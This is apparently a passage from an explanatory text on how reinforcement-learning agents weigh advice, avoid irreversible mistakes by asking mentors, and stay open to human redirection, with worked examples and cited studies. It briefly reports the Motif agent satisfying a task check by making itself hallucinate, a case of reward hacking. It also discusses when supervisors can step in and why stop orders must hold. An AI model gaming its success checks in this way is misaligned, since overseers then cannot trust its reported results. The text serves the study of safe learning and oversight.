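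The condition about the end of the task is easy to forget. Suppose that γ is 1 and an agent can finish in one place for a reward of 6 or in another for 5. If the designer leaves a potential of 4 on the second place, finishing there seems to be worth 9, so the agent learns the wrong policy.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any bonus of another form can make the agent learn a worse policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

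### What the proof leaves out

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(*s*) to the agent's initial estimates for every action in *s*. An agent trained with shaping and one that starts with those estimates make the same updates and, for a broad class of action-selection methods, behave identically. Like the advice that Maclin and Shavlik built into their network, shaping with a potential is therefore a first guess about value that experience can overwrite.

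This may take a long time. The proof guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that the agent will find it in the training it has or do well until then. In a task with many steps, a simple learner may correct only the last few estimates after its first failure and need many more attempts before the correction reaches the early ones.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler, direct bonuses that lack the guarantee. In the paper's tests on a simulated humanoid learning to run, potential-based bonuses made learning only slightly faster. But the results were much less sensitive to the size of the bonus, so an engineer would have less tuning to do.

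### Bonuses for progress through a plan

Choosing a potential for every situation by hand is tedious. In *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Grzes and Kudenko (2008) derived the potentials from a plan written in STRIPS, the notation that Shakey's planner used. The potential of a situation is the number of plan steps the agent has completed when it reaches that situation.

Their test was a maze of 13 by 18 squares containing six flags. The agent's reward depended on how many flags it carried to an exit. A game ended when the agent reached the exit, even with no flags, so it could easily learn to leave too early.

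The planner considered only which of seven areas the agent was in and which of the six flags it held, which gives 7 × 2⁶ = 448 combinations. The learner had to track the agent's exact square, which gives up to 14,976. A plan might be to go to room B, take flag E, take flag F and move on. The agent still had to learn how to walk to each flag, and it was free to ignore the plan.

Grzes and Kudenko found that these bonuses worked better than either no bonus or a bonus for each flag. A bonus for each flag encourages the agent to go to the nearest one, which may be a poor start to a tour of all six, while a plan can account for the whole tour.

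A plan passes through only a few of the 448 combinations, so the designer has to give the others a potential too. The obvious choice, zero, can keep the agent stuck on a faulty plan. Suppose the agent has completed five steps, γ is 0.99, and the sixth step is to go through a door that doesn't exist. If the agent leaves the plan to look for another way, its bonus is 0.99 × 0 − 5 = −5. It takes this loss immediately and could recover nearly all of it by returning to the plan, while the reward for a better route may be dozens of steps away.

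Grzes and Kudenko instead let the agent keep the potential of the last planned situation it visited. The penalty for leaving the plan is then only 0.05 (0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05), so the agent can explore almost freely. To keep an unplanned situation's potential from constantly changing, they stored the highest potential with which the agent had reached it.

### When the plan is wrong

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013) report in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* that, even with this change, a flawed plan slowed learning in the earlier work, and that in some cases the agent would have done better with no plan.

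In the flag maze, where each flag was now worth 100 points, some of the plans tested included flags that didn't exist, and others left out flags that did. With both kinds of error, the agents were still performing below their best after 50,000 games. An agent whose plan omits one flag out of six can earn 500 points by following it, so it may have little reason to look for the sixth.

The proof by Ng and colleagues is compatible with this result. The best policy in the maze was the same whether the plan was good or bad, but 50,000 games were too few for the agents to find it.

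Efthymiadis and colleagues got much better results by letting the agent correct its own plan. If it couldn't complete a step, it searched the maze for whatever the step required. If the search failed, it removed the false statement from its knowledge and made a new plan. If it came across a flag that wasn't in the plan, it added the flag and planned again. Within a few hundred games, these agents caught up with those that had a correct plan.

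Correcting a statement is faster because the agent does it only once. After the agent deletes the statement about a missing flag, the planner updates the potential of every situation that depended on the flag, while an ordinary learner has to discover each change through repeated visits. But the method works only if the agent can tell which statement was false. That is easy when the only possible mistakes concern flags and the agent can search the whole maze. It would be harder in a hospital, where a robot that fails to find a nurse can't conclude that she doesn't exist.

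### Weighing a teacher's approval

A person watching an agent can also approve or disapprove of what it does. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) treated approval as evidence about which action is best and used it to adjust the agent's choice directly. If the designer treated each approval as a reward instead, the agent might learn to do whatever earns praise.

Let *C* be the probability that a comment from the teacher is right, and let Δ be the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals. From the comments alone, the probability that the action is the best one is

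*C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ)

If the teacher is right 80% of the time and has approved of an action three times and disapproved once, Δ is 2. The probability is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94.

The agent multiplies this probability by the one it has learned, does the same for the other actions, and scales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose it has two actions and gives the recommended one a probability of 0.3. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.282 and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042, so the probability of the recommended action rises to 0.282 / 0.324, or about 0.87.

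The result depends heavily on *C*:

| Reliability *C* | Probability from the comments (Δ = 2) | Probability after combining with the agent's 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.99 |

When *C* is 0.5, the teacher is guessing and the agent ignores the comments. Below 0.5, the agent does better by avoiding what the teacher approves of. If the designer sets *C* to 1, a single net approval determines the agent's choice, however much experience it has.

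Griffith and colleagues tested the method in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. The method did at least as well as most of the alternatives and coped better with comments that were rare or often wrong. Using a program let the experimenters control how often the teacher was wrong, but its mistakes were random, which a real teacher's often aren't.

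The formula assumes that each comment is independent evidence. If a teacher makes random mistakes 20% of the time, most of five comments on the same action will be wrong only 6% of the time. A teacher who always misjudges the same 20% of situations is equally reliable overall, but in those situations all five comments will be wrong. Each comment multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the agent ends up with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of a bad action. To recover, it would need even stronger evidence of its own.

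### Unlearning, speed and weight

| Method | Can the agent unlearn bad advice? | How fast? | Who sets the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | No, as long as it receives the bonus | Never | The designer, through the size of the bonus |
| Potential-based shaping | Yes, in theory | As fast as it can correct its estimates, which may be slow in a long task | The designer, through the size of the potentials |
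| Plan-based shaping | Yes, in theory | Not within 50,000 games in the flag maze, but within a few hundred if the agent could correct the plan | The designer, through the increase in potential at each step |
| Policy shaping | Yes, if *C* is below 1 and the teacher doesn't keep repeating the mistake | When its own evidence outweighs the comments | The designer, or an estimate of the teacher's reliability |

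Plan-based shaping with some way of correcting the plan is a good choice when the plan is probably right in outline. Policy shaping is better when the teacher can judge actions but can't write a plan. It also makes the weight of the advice explicit, so an engineer can measure *C*, but would have to find the right size for a potential largely by trial and error.

None of these methods limits the damage an agent can do before it learns that the advice is bad. They are also unsuitable for an order to stop, which people don't want the agent to outgrow.

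### Language models as advisers

People get tired of commenting on an agent's actions long before the agent has finished learning. A language model can comment on millions of them, but its mistakes then reach the learner on the same scale. It can also suggest goals in a game that nobody has written a plan for.

In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a description of what an agent could see in the survival game Crafter and asked it for sensible next goals. The agent earned a bonus for achieving them. To stop the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly for the same easy goal, they removed goals it had already achieved in the same game.

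In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of short messages from NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, and choose the more promising one. They turned its preferences into a reward. An agent trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than one trained directly on the score, so the model's advice was good overall.

The agent did much worse when the task was to find a character called the Oracle. It learned to kill a monster and eat its body, which made it hallucinate. When another monster then looked like the Oracle, the game's test for success counted the task as complete. Klissarov and colleagues blamed the combination of the language model's reward and the task reward, since each produced reasonable behaviour by itself. Checking the model's advice separately would therefore have missed the problem.

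In *MaestroMotif* (2025), the same group extended this work by using a language model's preferences to provide a separate reward for each of several skills, such as exploring or trading. The model also writes code that chooses which skill to use. Reinforcement learning can make the agent better at trading, but that practice won't correct code that sends it to trade at the wrong time. The language model's plan therefore works as a program, while its advice about each skill reaches the agent through the reward.

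Another approach is to give a language model's advice less weight when its answers seem uncertain. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) measures this uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off. The more uncertain the answers, the less the advice affects the agent's choice. In a small grid world with three goals, these agents did better than agents without advice and agents that gave the advice the same weight every time. Wrong advice tended to come with higher uncertainty, though the model was still overconfident.

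This helps only with mistakes that the language model makes inconsistently. If it gives the same wrong answer on every run, it will seem certain. For the same reason, repeated answers to the same question aren't independent comments for the policy-shaping formula, and an engineer should count them as one.

A language model's rating of its own advice is also a poor basis for the weight. In tests by Oota and colleagues, a language model's ratings of plans were only weakly related to whether the agent succeeded. Comparing the advice with results is safer. Suppose the hospital robot has used both corridors often enough in 200 situations to know which is better in each. If the language model picked the better one in 150 of them, *C* is 150/200, or 0.75.

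The average can hide a difference between day and night, though. The model might have been right in 140 of 150 daytime situations but only 10 of 50 at night, when staff lock some of the doors. An engineer who sets *C* to 0.75 everywhere would give the advice too little weight by day and far too much at night. With separate estimates of 0.93 and 0.20, the robot would follow the advice by day and tend to choose against it at night.

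The language models in these experiments were much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which probably give better advice. Measuring *C* is still necessary with better advisers, because a model that is right 95% of the time would get so much weight that the agent would take longer to overcome each remaining mistake.

### Has the agent outgrown its advice?

The simplest way to test whether the advice still helps is to switch it off in a sample of test runs. This means scoring an agent that learns from bonuses only on the original task, and letting an agent that uses policy shaping choose actions from its own probabilities. Suppose the robot delivers on time in 70% of 500 trips without the advice and 62% of another 500 with it. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, so the advice is now making the robot perform worse, and the engineer should give the advice less weight.

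The bonuses can give an earlier warning. If the agent's total bonus keeps rising while the number of completed deliveries stays the same, the agent is probably collecting bonuses by going in circles. With potential-based shaping, the total for a completed trip should depend only on where the trip began. If two trips from the same ward end with different totals, the potentials or the code that calculates the bonuses must contain a mistake.

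A designer can also usefully list the actions the agent has hardly ever tried because someone advised against them. In the earlier example, the robot needed about 140 trips to overcome a false warning about the west corridor. If its log shows only two trips west in the past year, its low estimate for that corridor still mostly reflects the adviser's opinion.

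## Limiting the harm from bad advice

Policy shaping needs an estimate of how often the teacher is right. A designer who has just connected an agent to a new adviser has no such estimate, but can still build an agent whose losses from bad advice stay below a known limit. These limits can be proved with few or no assumptions about the quality of the advice, as long as the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that can't recover needs someone whose judgement the designer already trusts.

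### Choosing among several advisers

Suppose ten advisers each tell the hospital robot before every trip to take the east or west corridor. After the trip, the robot learns which corridor was faster, and so which advisers were right.

If one adviser is never wrong, but the robot doesn't know which, the robot can follow the majority and drop every adviser who makes a mistake. Each time the robot goes the wrong way, it drops at least half of the remaining advisers, so with ten advisers it makes at most three mistakes.

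Real advisers are rarely perfect, and this rule would soon leave the robot with nobody to ask. An algorithm called *Hedge* lowers an adviser's weight gradually instead:

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Before each trip, pick an adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow their advice.
3. After the trip, give each adviser a loss from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong), and multiply their weight by *e*^(−η × loss).

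The number η sets how fast an adviser loses weight. *Regret* is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single adviser. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that with *N* advisers and *T* rounds, the regret is at most

(ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

They prove this for an agent that averages its advisers' predictions, but the bound also holds for the expected regret of an agent that picks an adviser at random. The best choice of η is √(8 ln *N*/*T*), which makes the bound √((*T*/2) ln *N*). For 10 advisers and 10,000 trips, η is 0.043, so each mistake reduces an adviser's weight by about 4%, and the regret is at most about 107. If the best adviser is wrong on 1,000 trips, the robot will go the wrong way on at most about 1,107 trips on average.

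The proof tracks the total weight of all the advisers, which starts at *N*. The robot can have a high expected loss on a trip only if advisers with much of the weight were wrong, and in that case the total shrinks quickly. If *L* is the robot's total expected loss, the total weight after *T* trips is at most *N* × *e*^(−η*L* + η²*T*/8). But the total can't be less than the best adviser's own weight, which is *e*^(−η*L*\*) if that adviser's loss is *L*\*. Therefore

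*e*^(−η*L*\*) ≤ *N* × *e*^(−η*L* + η²*T*/8)

and taking logarithms gives the bound on *L* − *L*\*.

The bound grows more slowly than the number of trips. With 10 advisers, it is 10.7 over 100 trips, or 0.11 a trip, and 107 over 10,000 trips, or 0.011 a trip. It also grows very slowly with the number of advisers. Over 10,000 trips, having 1,000 advisers instead of 10 raises it from 107 to 186, so a designer can add advisers of doubtful quality without raising the bound much.

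A designer who doesn't know how many trips there will be can lower η over time, which roughly doubles the bound. One who knows that the best adviser will be wrong only 100 times can choose a higher η and reduce the bound from 107 to 24.

### What the bound leaves out

Hedge only keeps the robot's number of errors close to that of its best adviser. If that adviser is wrong on 4,000 of 10,000 trips, the robot may be wrong on about 4,107.

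The comparison also uses a single adviser for the whole period. Suppose adviser A has made 500 fewer mistakes than adviser B by the time builders change the corridors, and from then on A is always wrong and B is always right. The robot will favour A for another 500 trips. An engineer can spot this by comparing each adviser's recent record with its weight.

When advisers differ in a predictable way, such as between day and night, the designer can add combinations like "follow A by day and B at night" to the list, each counting as one more adviser. Ten advisers make 100 such combinations, and the bound for 100 advisers over 10,000 trips is 152.

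Hedge also requires data on how every adviser's suggestion would have turned out. Often, a robot that goes east can't tell how long the west corridor would have taken. Some versions of the algorithm work without this data, but they need more trials.

The most serious omission is the effect of actions on future situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this kind of regret compares the agent with alternatives that face the same series of situations. Suppose the robot follows bad advice on its second trip, falls down the stairs and breaks. Every adviser then has a loss of 1 on each of the remaining 9,998 trips, because no advice can move a broken robot, so the robot's regret for those trips is zero. An adviser who warned it about the stairs would have kept it working for all 10,000 trips, but Hedge gives that adviser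 credit for only one.

### A single forecast

An agent with one adviser and one decision to make can't spread its risk as Hedge does. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina studied this case using the *ski-rental problem* in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024), a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper.

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, but she doesn't know how long the season will last. With hindsight, she would buy on the first day of a season of 10 days or more and rent throughout a shorter one. Her *competitive ratio* is the highest possible ratio of what she pays to what she would have paid with hindsight.

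The hospital robot has the same problem when it finds the fire door shut. Waiting is like renting, because each minute of waiting adds a minute to the delay, while taking a 10-minute detour is like buying.

Without a forecast, the skier can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. At worst, she pays 19 when the best possible cost was 10, a ratio of 1.9, and no fixed rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

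If she trusts a forecast completely, she buys on day 1 when it predicts a long season. If the season ends that evening, she has paid 10 instead of 1. When it predicts a short season, she keeps renting however long the season lasts, so the ratio has no limit.

Kumar and colleagues' rule lies between these two. The designer picks a number λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is for at least 10 days, the skier buys at the start of day 10λ, and otherwise at the start of day 10/λ, rounding up in both cases. With λ = 0.5, she buys on day 5 or day 20:

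- If the forecast correctly predicts a long season, she pays 4 in rent and 10 for the skis. The ratio is 14/10, or 1.4.
- If it wrongly predicts a long season, the worst case is that the season ends on day 5, just after she has bought the skis. The ratio is 14/5, or 2.8.
- A correct forecast of a short season costs her nothing extra, since she rents throughout.
- If it wrongly predicts a short season, the worst case is that she is still skiing on day 20. She pays 19 in rent and 10 for the skis, and the ratio is 29/10, or 2.9.

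A very wrong forecast can do less harm than a moderately wrong one. For example, if the season ends on day 2, before a skier has bought her skis, she has lost nothing.

| Rule | Buys on day (long/short forecast) | Long forecast, right | Long forecast, worst error | Short forecast, worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast completely | 1 / never | 1.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| λ = 0.2 | 2 / 50 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
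| λ = 0.5 | 5 / 20 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| λ = 0.8 | 8 / 13 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Ignore the forecast | 10 / 10 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

For any price, the ratio is at most 1 + λ when the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ no matter how wrong it is. A smaller λ therefore means more trust in the forecast, but the reverse is true in the same paper's other problem, sharing a computer among jobs of unknown length.

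### Choosing how much to trust the forecast

In this problem, a little caution costs the skier little. Compared with complete trust, λ = 0.2 costs 1 more when a long forecast is right, but it cuts the ratio for the worst wrong long forecast from 10 to 5.5 and caps the damage from a wrong short one. Each further reduction in the worst case costs more. Going from λ = 0.2 to 0.5 adds 3 to the cost when a long forecast is right and lowers the worst ratio across both kinds of forecast from 5.9 to 2.9.

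These bounds hold however good or bad the forecast is, so they can't determine the best λ. A designer who knows nothing about the forecast can start from the largest loss they could accept. One with a good record of past forecasts should also calculate the average cost, because protecting against every possible season may be wasteful. For example, if seasons always last either 5 days or 30, the λ = 0.5 rule costs 14 after any long forecast, while buying on day 1 always costs 10.

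Picking the day at random, with suitable probabilities, gives better bounds on the average cost. If skis cost 100 and λ is 0.5, the two bounds fall from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.61. The 2018 paper's formula gives 2.58 for the second bound, an error Kumar and colleagues later corrected. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) repeats the uncorrected formula.

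With λ = 0.5, the robot at the fire door waits four minutes before detouring if the adviser predicts a long closure, and 19 if the adviser predicts a short one. An engineer can use the robot's log to check the choice of λ. If forecasts of a long closure are nearly always right and the robot still waits four minutes each time, it should rely on them more. If it often starts a detour just before the door opens, that suggests it should rely on them less.

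### Predicted values in a longer task

Unlike the skier, who only has to decide when to buy, a robot crossing a hospital makes many decisions, and a wrong value for one situation can distort its estimates for the situations that lead to it. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, proved that such tasks involve a similar trade-off. Their agent starts with a predicted value for every action in every situation. The predictions might come from a simulator or a robot that has already learned a similar task.

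The method is easiest to follow with a single decision. Suppose the robot has 100 possible routes to the laboratory and will make 10,000 trips:

1. For each route, the robot keeps a range of plausible values based on its trips so far.
2. For the first 10,000λ trips, it ignores the predictions and takes the route whose range reaches highest.
3. After that, it takes the route with the highest predicted value. If a prediction lies outside the route's range, the robot first moves it to the nearest end of the range.

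If the prediction for a poor route is too high, the robot tries the route, the range narrows, and the prediction comes down. A prediction that is too low for the best route is more dangerous, because the robot may have no reason to take that route. The trips in step 2 are meant to catch this mistake.

Golowich and Moitra call a set of predictions a *distillation* if it never underrates the best action. They show why this matters with two sets of predictions that each contain one error. The first set predicts the same value for every route, which is correct for all but the best route, whose true value is higher. Nearly all these predictions are accurate, but they don't help the robot identify the best route. In the second set, the only error is in the prediction for another route. Even if that prediction is far too high, the robot can soon discover the error. As with the advice about the two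 corridors, the robot takes longer to correct a mistaken warning than a mistaken recommendation.

Here regret is the reward the agent misses by not always taking the best action. For *A* routes and *T* trips, learning without predictions has a regret of about √(*AT*), or 1,000 in this example. If the predictions are a distillation in which *G* inferior routes look at least as good as the best one really is, the regret is about

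√(*GT*) + √(λ*AT*)

For predictions of any quality, the bound is about √(*AT*/λ). With one misleading route and λ = 0.25, the bounds are 600 for a distillation and 2,000 for arbitrary predictions. With λ = 0.04, they are 300 and 5,000. These formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so only their relative sizes mean much. As λ approaches 0.01, the bound for arbitrary predictions approaches 10,000, which is the most the robot could earn, so it no longer offers any protection.

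In tasks with several steps, the agent needs a separate period of exploration for each situation and a more complicated way of correcting the predictions. The guarantee also becomes much weaker. Suppose a task has 100 situations, 4 actions and 10 steps. Even with λ close to 1, the bound for arbitrary predictions is about 2,000,000 × √*T*, where *T* is the total number of steps. Since the reward is at most 1 per step, the bound is useful only after more than 4 trillion steps. Golowich and Moitra did not try to make the bound as small as possible. Their result shows that an agent can use value predictions and still have bounded regret, but an engineer can't use the formula to predict a real robot's losses.

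A designer may also find it hard to tell what a particular λ means for a new task. In another version of the algorithm, the designer sets the largest regret they would accept from bad predictions, and the algorithm relies on the predictions as much as that limit allows. The limit can't be much lower than the regret of learning without predictions.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Golowich and Moitra's agent starts afresh on each attempt, so it can try a bad action and learn from it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example of an agent that can't recover from a bad action. The agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 every time, and the other puts the agent in a *trap*, where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, because its first action may lead to the trap.

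Learning by trial and error makes this worse over time. If the robot explores by taking the stairs 1% of the times it passes them, it has a 63% chance of falling within 100 passes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). According to Kosoy, algorithms with regret guarantees for a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

The agent therefore needs some knowledge that it didn't get by trying things. A designer could try to program in every danger, but people often recognise dangers they can't describe precisely. The alternative is to let the agent ask a mentor, who might be a person or a program the designer already trusts.

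### Delegating uncertain actions

In Kosoy's design, the agent can let an adviser make any single decision for it. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. The adviser can otherwise be quite poor. If no action is a trap, even an adviser who chooses at random is good enough.

The agent also starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis in proportion to its current probability and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't yet ruled out. If so, the action is safe, and if not, the agent delegates to the adviser.

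Suppose the robot reaches a junction with stairs on one side, and has two hypotheses about which side they are on. Under both, the adviser would always turn away from the stairs. Neither direction is safe under both hypotheses, so the robot lets the adviser choose. The adviser goes left, which rules out the hypothesis that the stairs are on the left, and the robot never needs to ask about that junction again.

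Kosoy proved that the agent's regret becomes a shrinking share of the possible reward as it plans further ahead. If it plans about *h* steps ahead, the regret grows like *h*^(3/4) and the number of delegations like *h*^(1/4). For 10,000 steps, these are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by factors that depend on the task. One factor is the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is about 32 for ten hypotheses. That alone would raise the bound on regret to about 32,000, more than the agent could earn in 10,000 steps. The bound would fall below the possible reward only beyond about a million steps.

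### Assuming the worst

Ten hypotheses are far too few to model a hospital. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models, as long as the true one is on it. Their agent selects models from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a set threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

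For example, a robot can take a familiar corridor worth 0.6 or a new lift. It assigns 94% probability to a model in which the lift is worth 0.9, and 4% to one in which the lift breaks down and is worth 0. If β is 0.90, the robot considers only the first model and takes the lift. If β is 0.95, it must also consider the second, so the lift's worst value is 0 and the robot takes the corridor.

An agent this cautious might never learn anything new, so it sometimes lets the mentor act. To decide when, it picks a likely model of the world and a likely model of the mentor, and estimates how well the mentor would do. It defers if that estimate is higher than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of 0.

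Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking falls towards zero. This part of the result holds for any mentor whose policy is on the agent's list of possible mentors, even a bad or unsafe one.

The safety guarantee is that, with a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one the designer can't describe. This is because the agent's list includes a model in which the event ends all future reward. Until the event happens, nothing the agent observes can be evidence against that model. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering the model, causing the event always looks worthless.

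How high β must be depends on the probability *w* that the agent gave this model at the start. The chance that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*

If *w* is 1 in 1,000, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a negative number. A 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. An agent with a β that high would be extremely reluctant to do anything new, even something helpful, because the formula treats the first robot to flood a ward the same as the first to find a faster route.

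If the mentor causes an event once, the guarantee no longer covers it. The agent may also behave quite differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2. The agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time, however high β is.

The safety guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results about matching the mentor and asking less often describe only the long run, so they don't limit how many questions the agent asks or how much reward it misses before then. Running the agent exactly would also take far too much computation except with very simple sets of models. An engineer could still apply the idea by having several models rate an action and using the lowest rating.

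### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues do not need a list of possible worlds because they assume that similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, they assume it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the loss of safety at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

In each round, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who has a fixed policy and shows what they would do. The reward for an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe, but the agent never observes it. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over all rounds, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's.

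This standard is much stricter than the one for Hedge. A regret of 107 over 10,000 rounds is small on average. But if each of those 107 mistakes carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent would have only a 34% chance of surviving them all (0.99¹⁰⁷).

Plaut and colleagues first proved that similarity alone isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with a right answer that is independent of the others. The agent can't ask about every region, so it has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

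The problem becomes solvable if the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple family. For example, the mentor might send the robot through a doorway whenever the doorway is wider than some fixed width, which the agent has to discover. For some families, the proof also requires the situations to be somewhat spread out, so that an opponent can't choose each one exactly.

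The agent then runs Hedge on the possible policies, treating each as an adviser, and asks the mentor at random times to find out which policies are right. When Hedge selects an action, the agent looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor what to do. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one.

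With this algorithm, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks fall towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The share of rounds falls very slowly, though, if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With *n* numbers and *T* rounds, the bound on the share is about *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of 1,000,000 rounds with a question |
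|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 72% |

These are upper limits, and an agent might need fewer questions in practice. But a robot's camera produces millions of numbers, so a designer would have to reduce them to a few that matter before the guarantee became useful.

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world where its actions have permanent effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues present an algorithm that can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Its regret and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the time it runs, even with infinitely many possible situations. They suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn a high reward and learn to manage without help in such a world, with no chance to start again.

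### When the mentor or the agent is wrong

An agent that performs like its mentor also runs the same risks. A mentor who avoids catastrophe in 99.99% of rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 rounds. In Kosoy's design, a mentor who might enter a trap can mislead the agent into treating the action that leads there as safe.

If the agent keeps asking questions in a large share of rounds, it may be treating trivial differences as new situations. If it almost stops asking within days, it may be treating dangerous differences as trivial. An engineer can check for this second problem by showing the mentor a sample of rounds in which the agent didn't ask. If the mentor would have objected to many of the actions, the agent is too confident.

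A sample with no dangerous actions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1% of the agent's unaided actions were dangerous, a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. At that rate, the agent would take about 100 dangerous actions in every 10,000. When a single mistake would be a disaster, the designer should also block it physically, for example with a gate across the stairs.

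In all of these designs, the agent decides when to ask for help, so a mentor who notices the robot heading for the stairs can't step in unless it asks. Cohen and Hutter mention other systems in which the mentor watches and can intervene at any time, but they warn that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous series of actions. For example, a nurse who would never wheel a trolley through a fire exit might not realise that the robot is heading for one until it is outside.

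## Keeping people able to redirect the agent

An agent that decides when to ask for help won't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected, so its supervisors need ways to step in unasked. They can approve the plan before the agent starts, edit it, or order the agent to stop or do something else. Approval helps people predict the agent only if the plan matches what the agent then does, and an edit redirects the agent only if its actions change as a result. A stop order limits the harm when approval and editing have failed, so it should work even when the agent calculates that it should continue.

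### Can users recognise a bad plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the assistant worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. All participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct result.

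Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, so the assistant left one out. A tutorial had explained that each step should contain only one action, and users who could edit the plan only had to split the step in two.

| Task | Plan | Distrusted the plan (no control) | Success with no control | Success with editing and correcting |
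|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 21% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm | Good | 6% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Good | 13% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 19% | 6% | 22% |

Participants with no control distrusted flawed plans 14% of the time on average and good plans 13% of the time, so their approval was almost no indication of whether a plan was good. If 10% of an assistant's plans are flawed, about 10% of the plans that such users approve will be flawed too.

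Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks, because the credit card plan usually worked even though it fell short of the researchers' standard. But the currency plan never worked without editing, and 89% of the participants with no control trusted it.

Editing plans repaired a few bad ones and damaged some good ones. Among people who could only edit plans, success on the currency task rose from 0% to 10%, but success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75%. Correcting actions helped most with the trip task, where the plan was good but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even so, users who could only correct actions succeeded just 23% of the time. Across all six tasks, the average success rate was 54% with no control and 56% with both kinds of control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taking part also required more mental effort and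 made people less confident.

He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical layout made them convincing. Participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, so people spending their own money might check more carefully. The model was also old. A newer one would probably write better plans with fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

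### Planning with the agent

In that experiment, users couldn't change the plan once the assistant had started. Someone who noticed halfway through that a step was missing had no way to add it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that keeps the plan open to changes:

1. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question about it.
2. The agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language.
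3. The user edits the list, or asks for changes in a message, and then accepts it.
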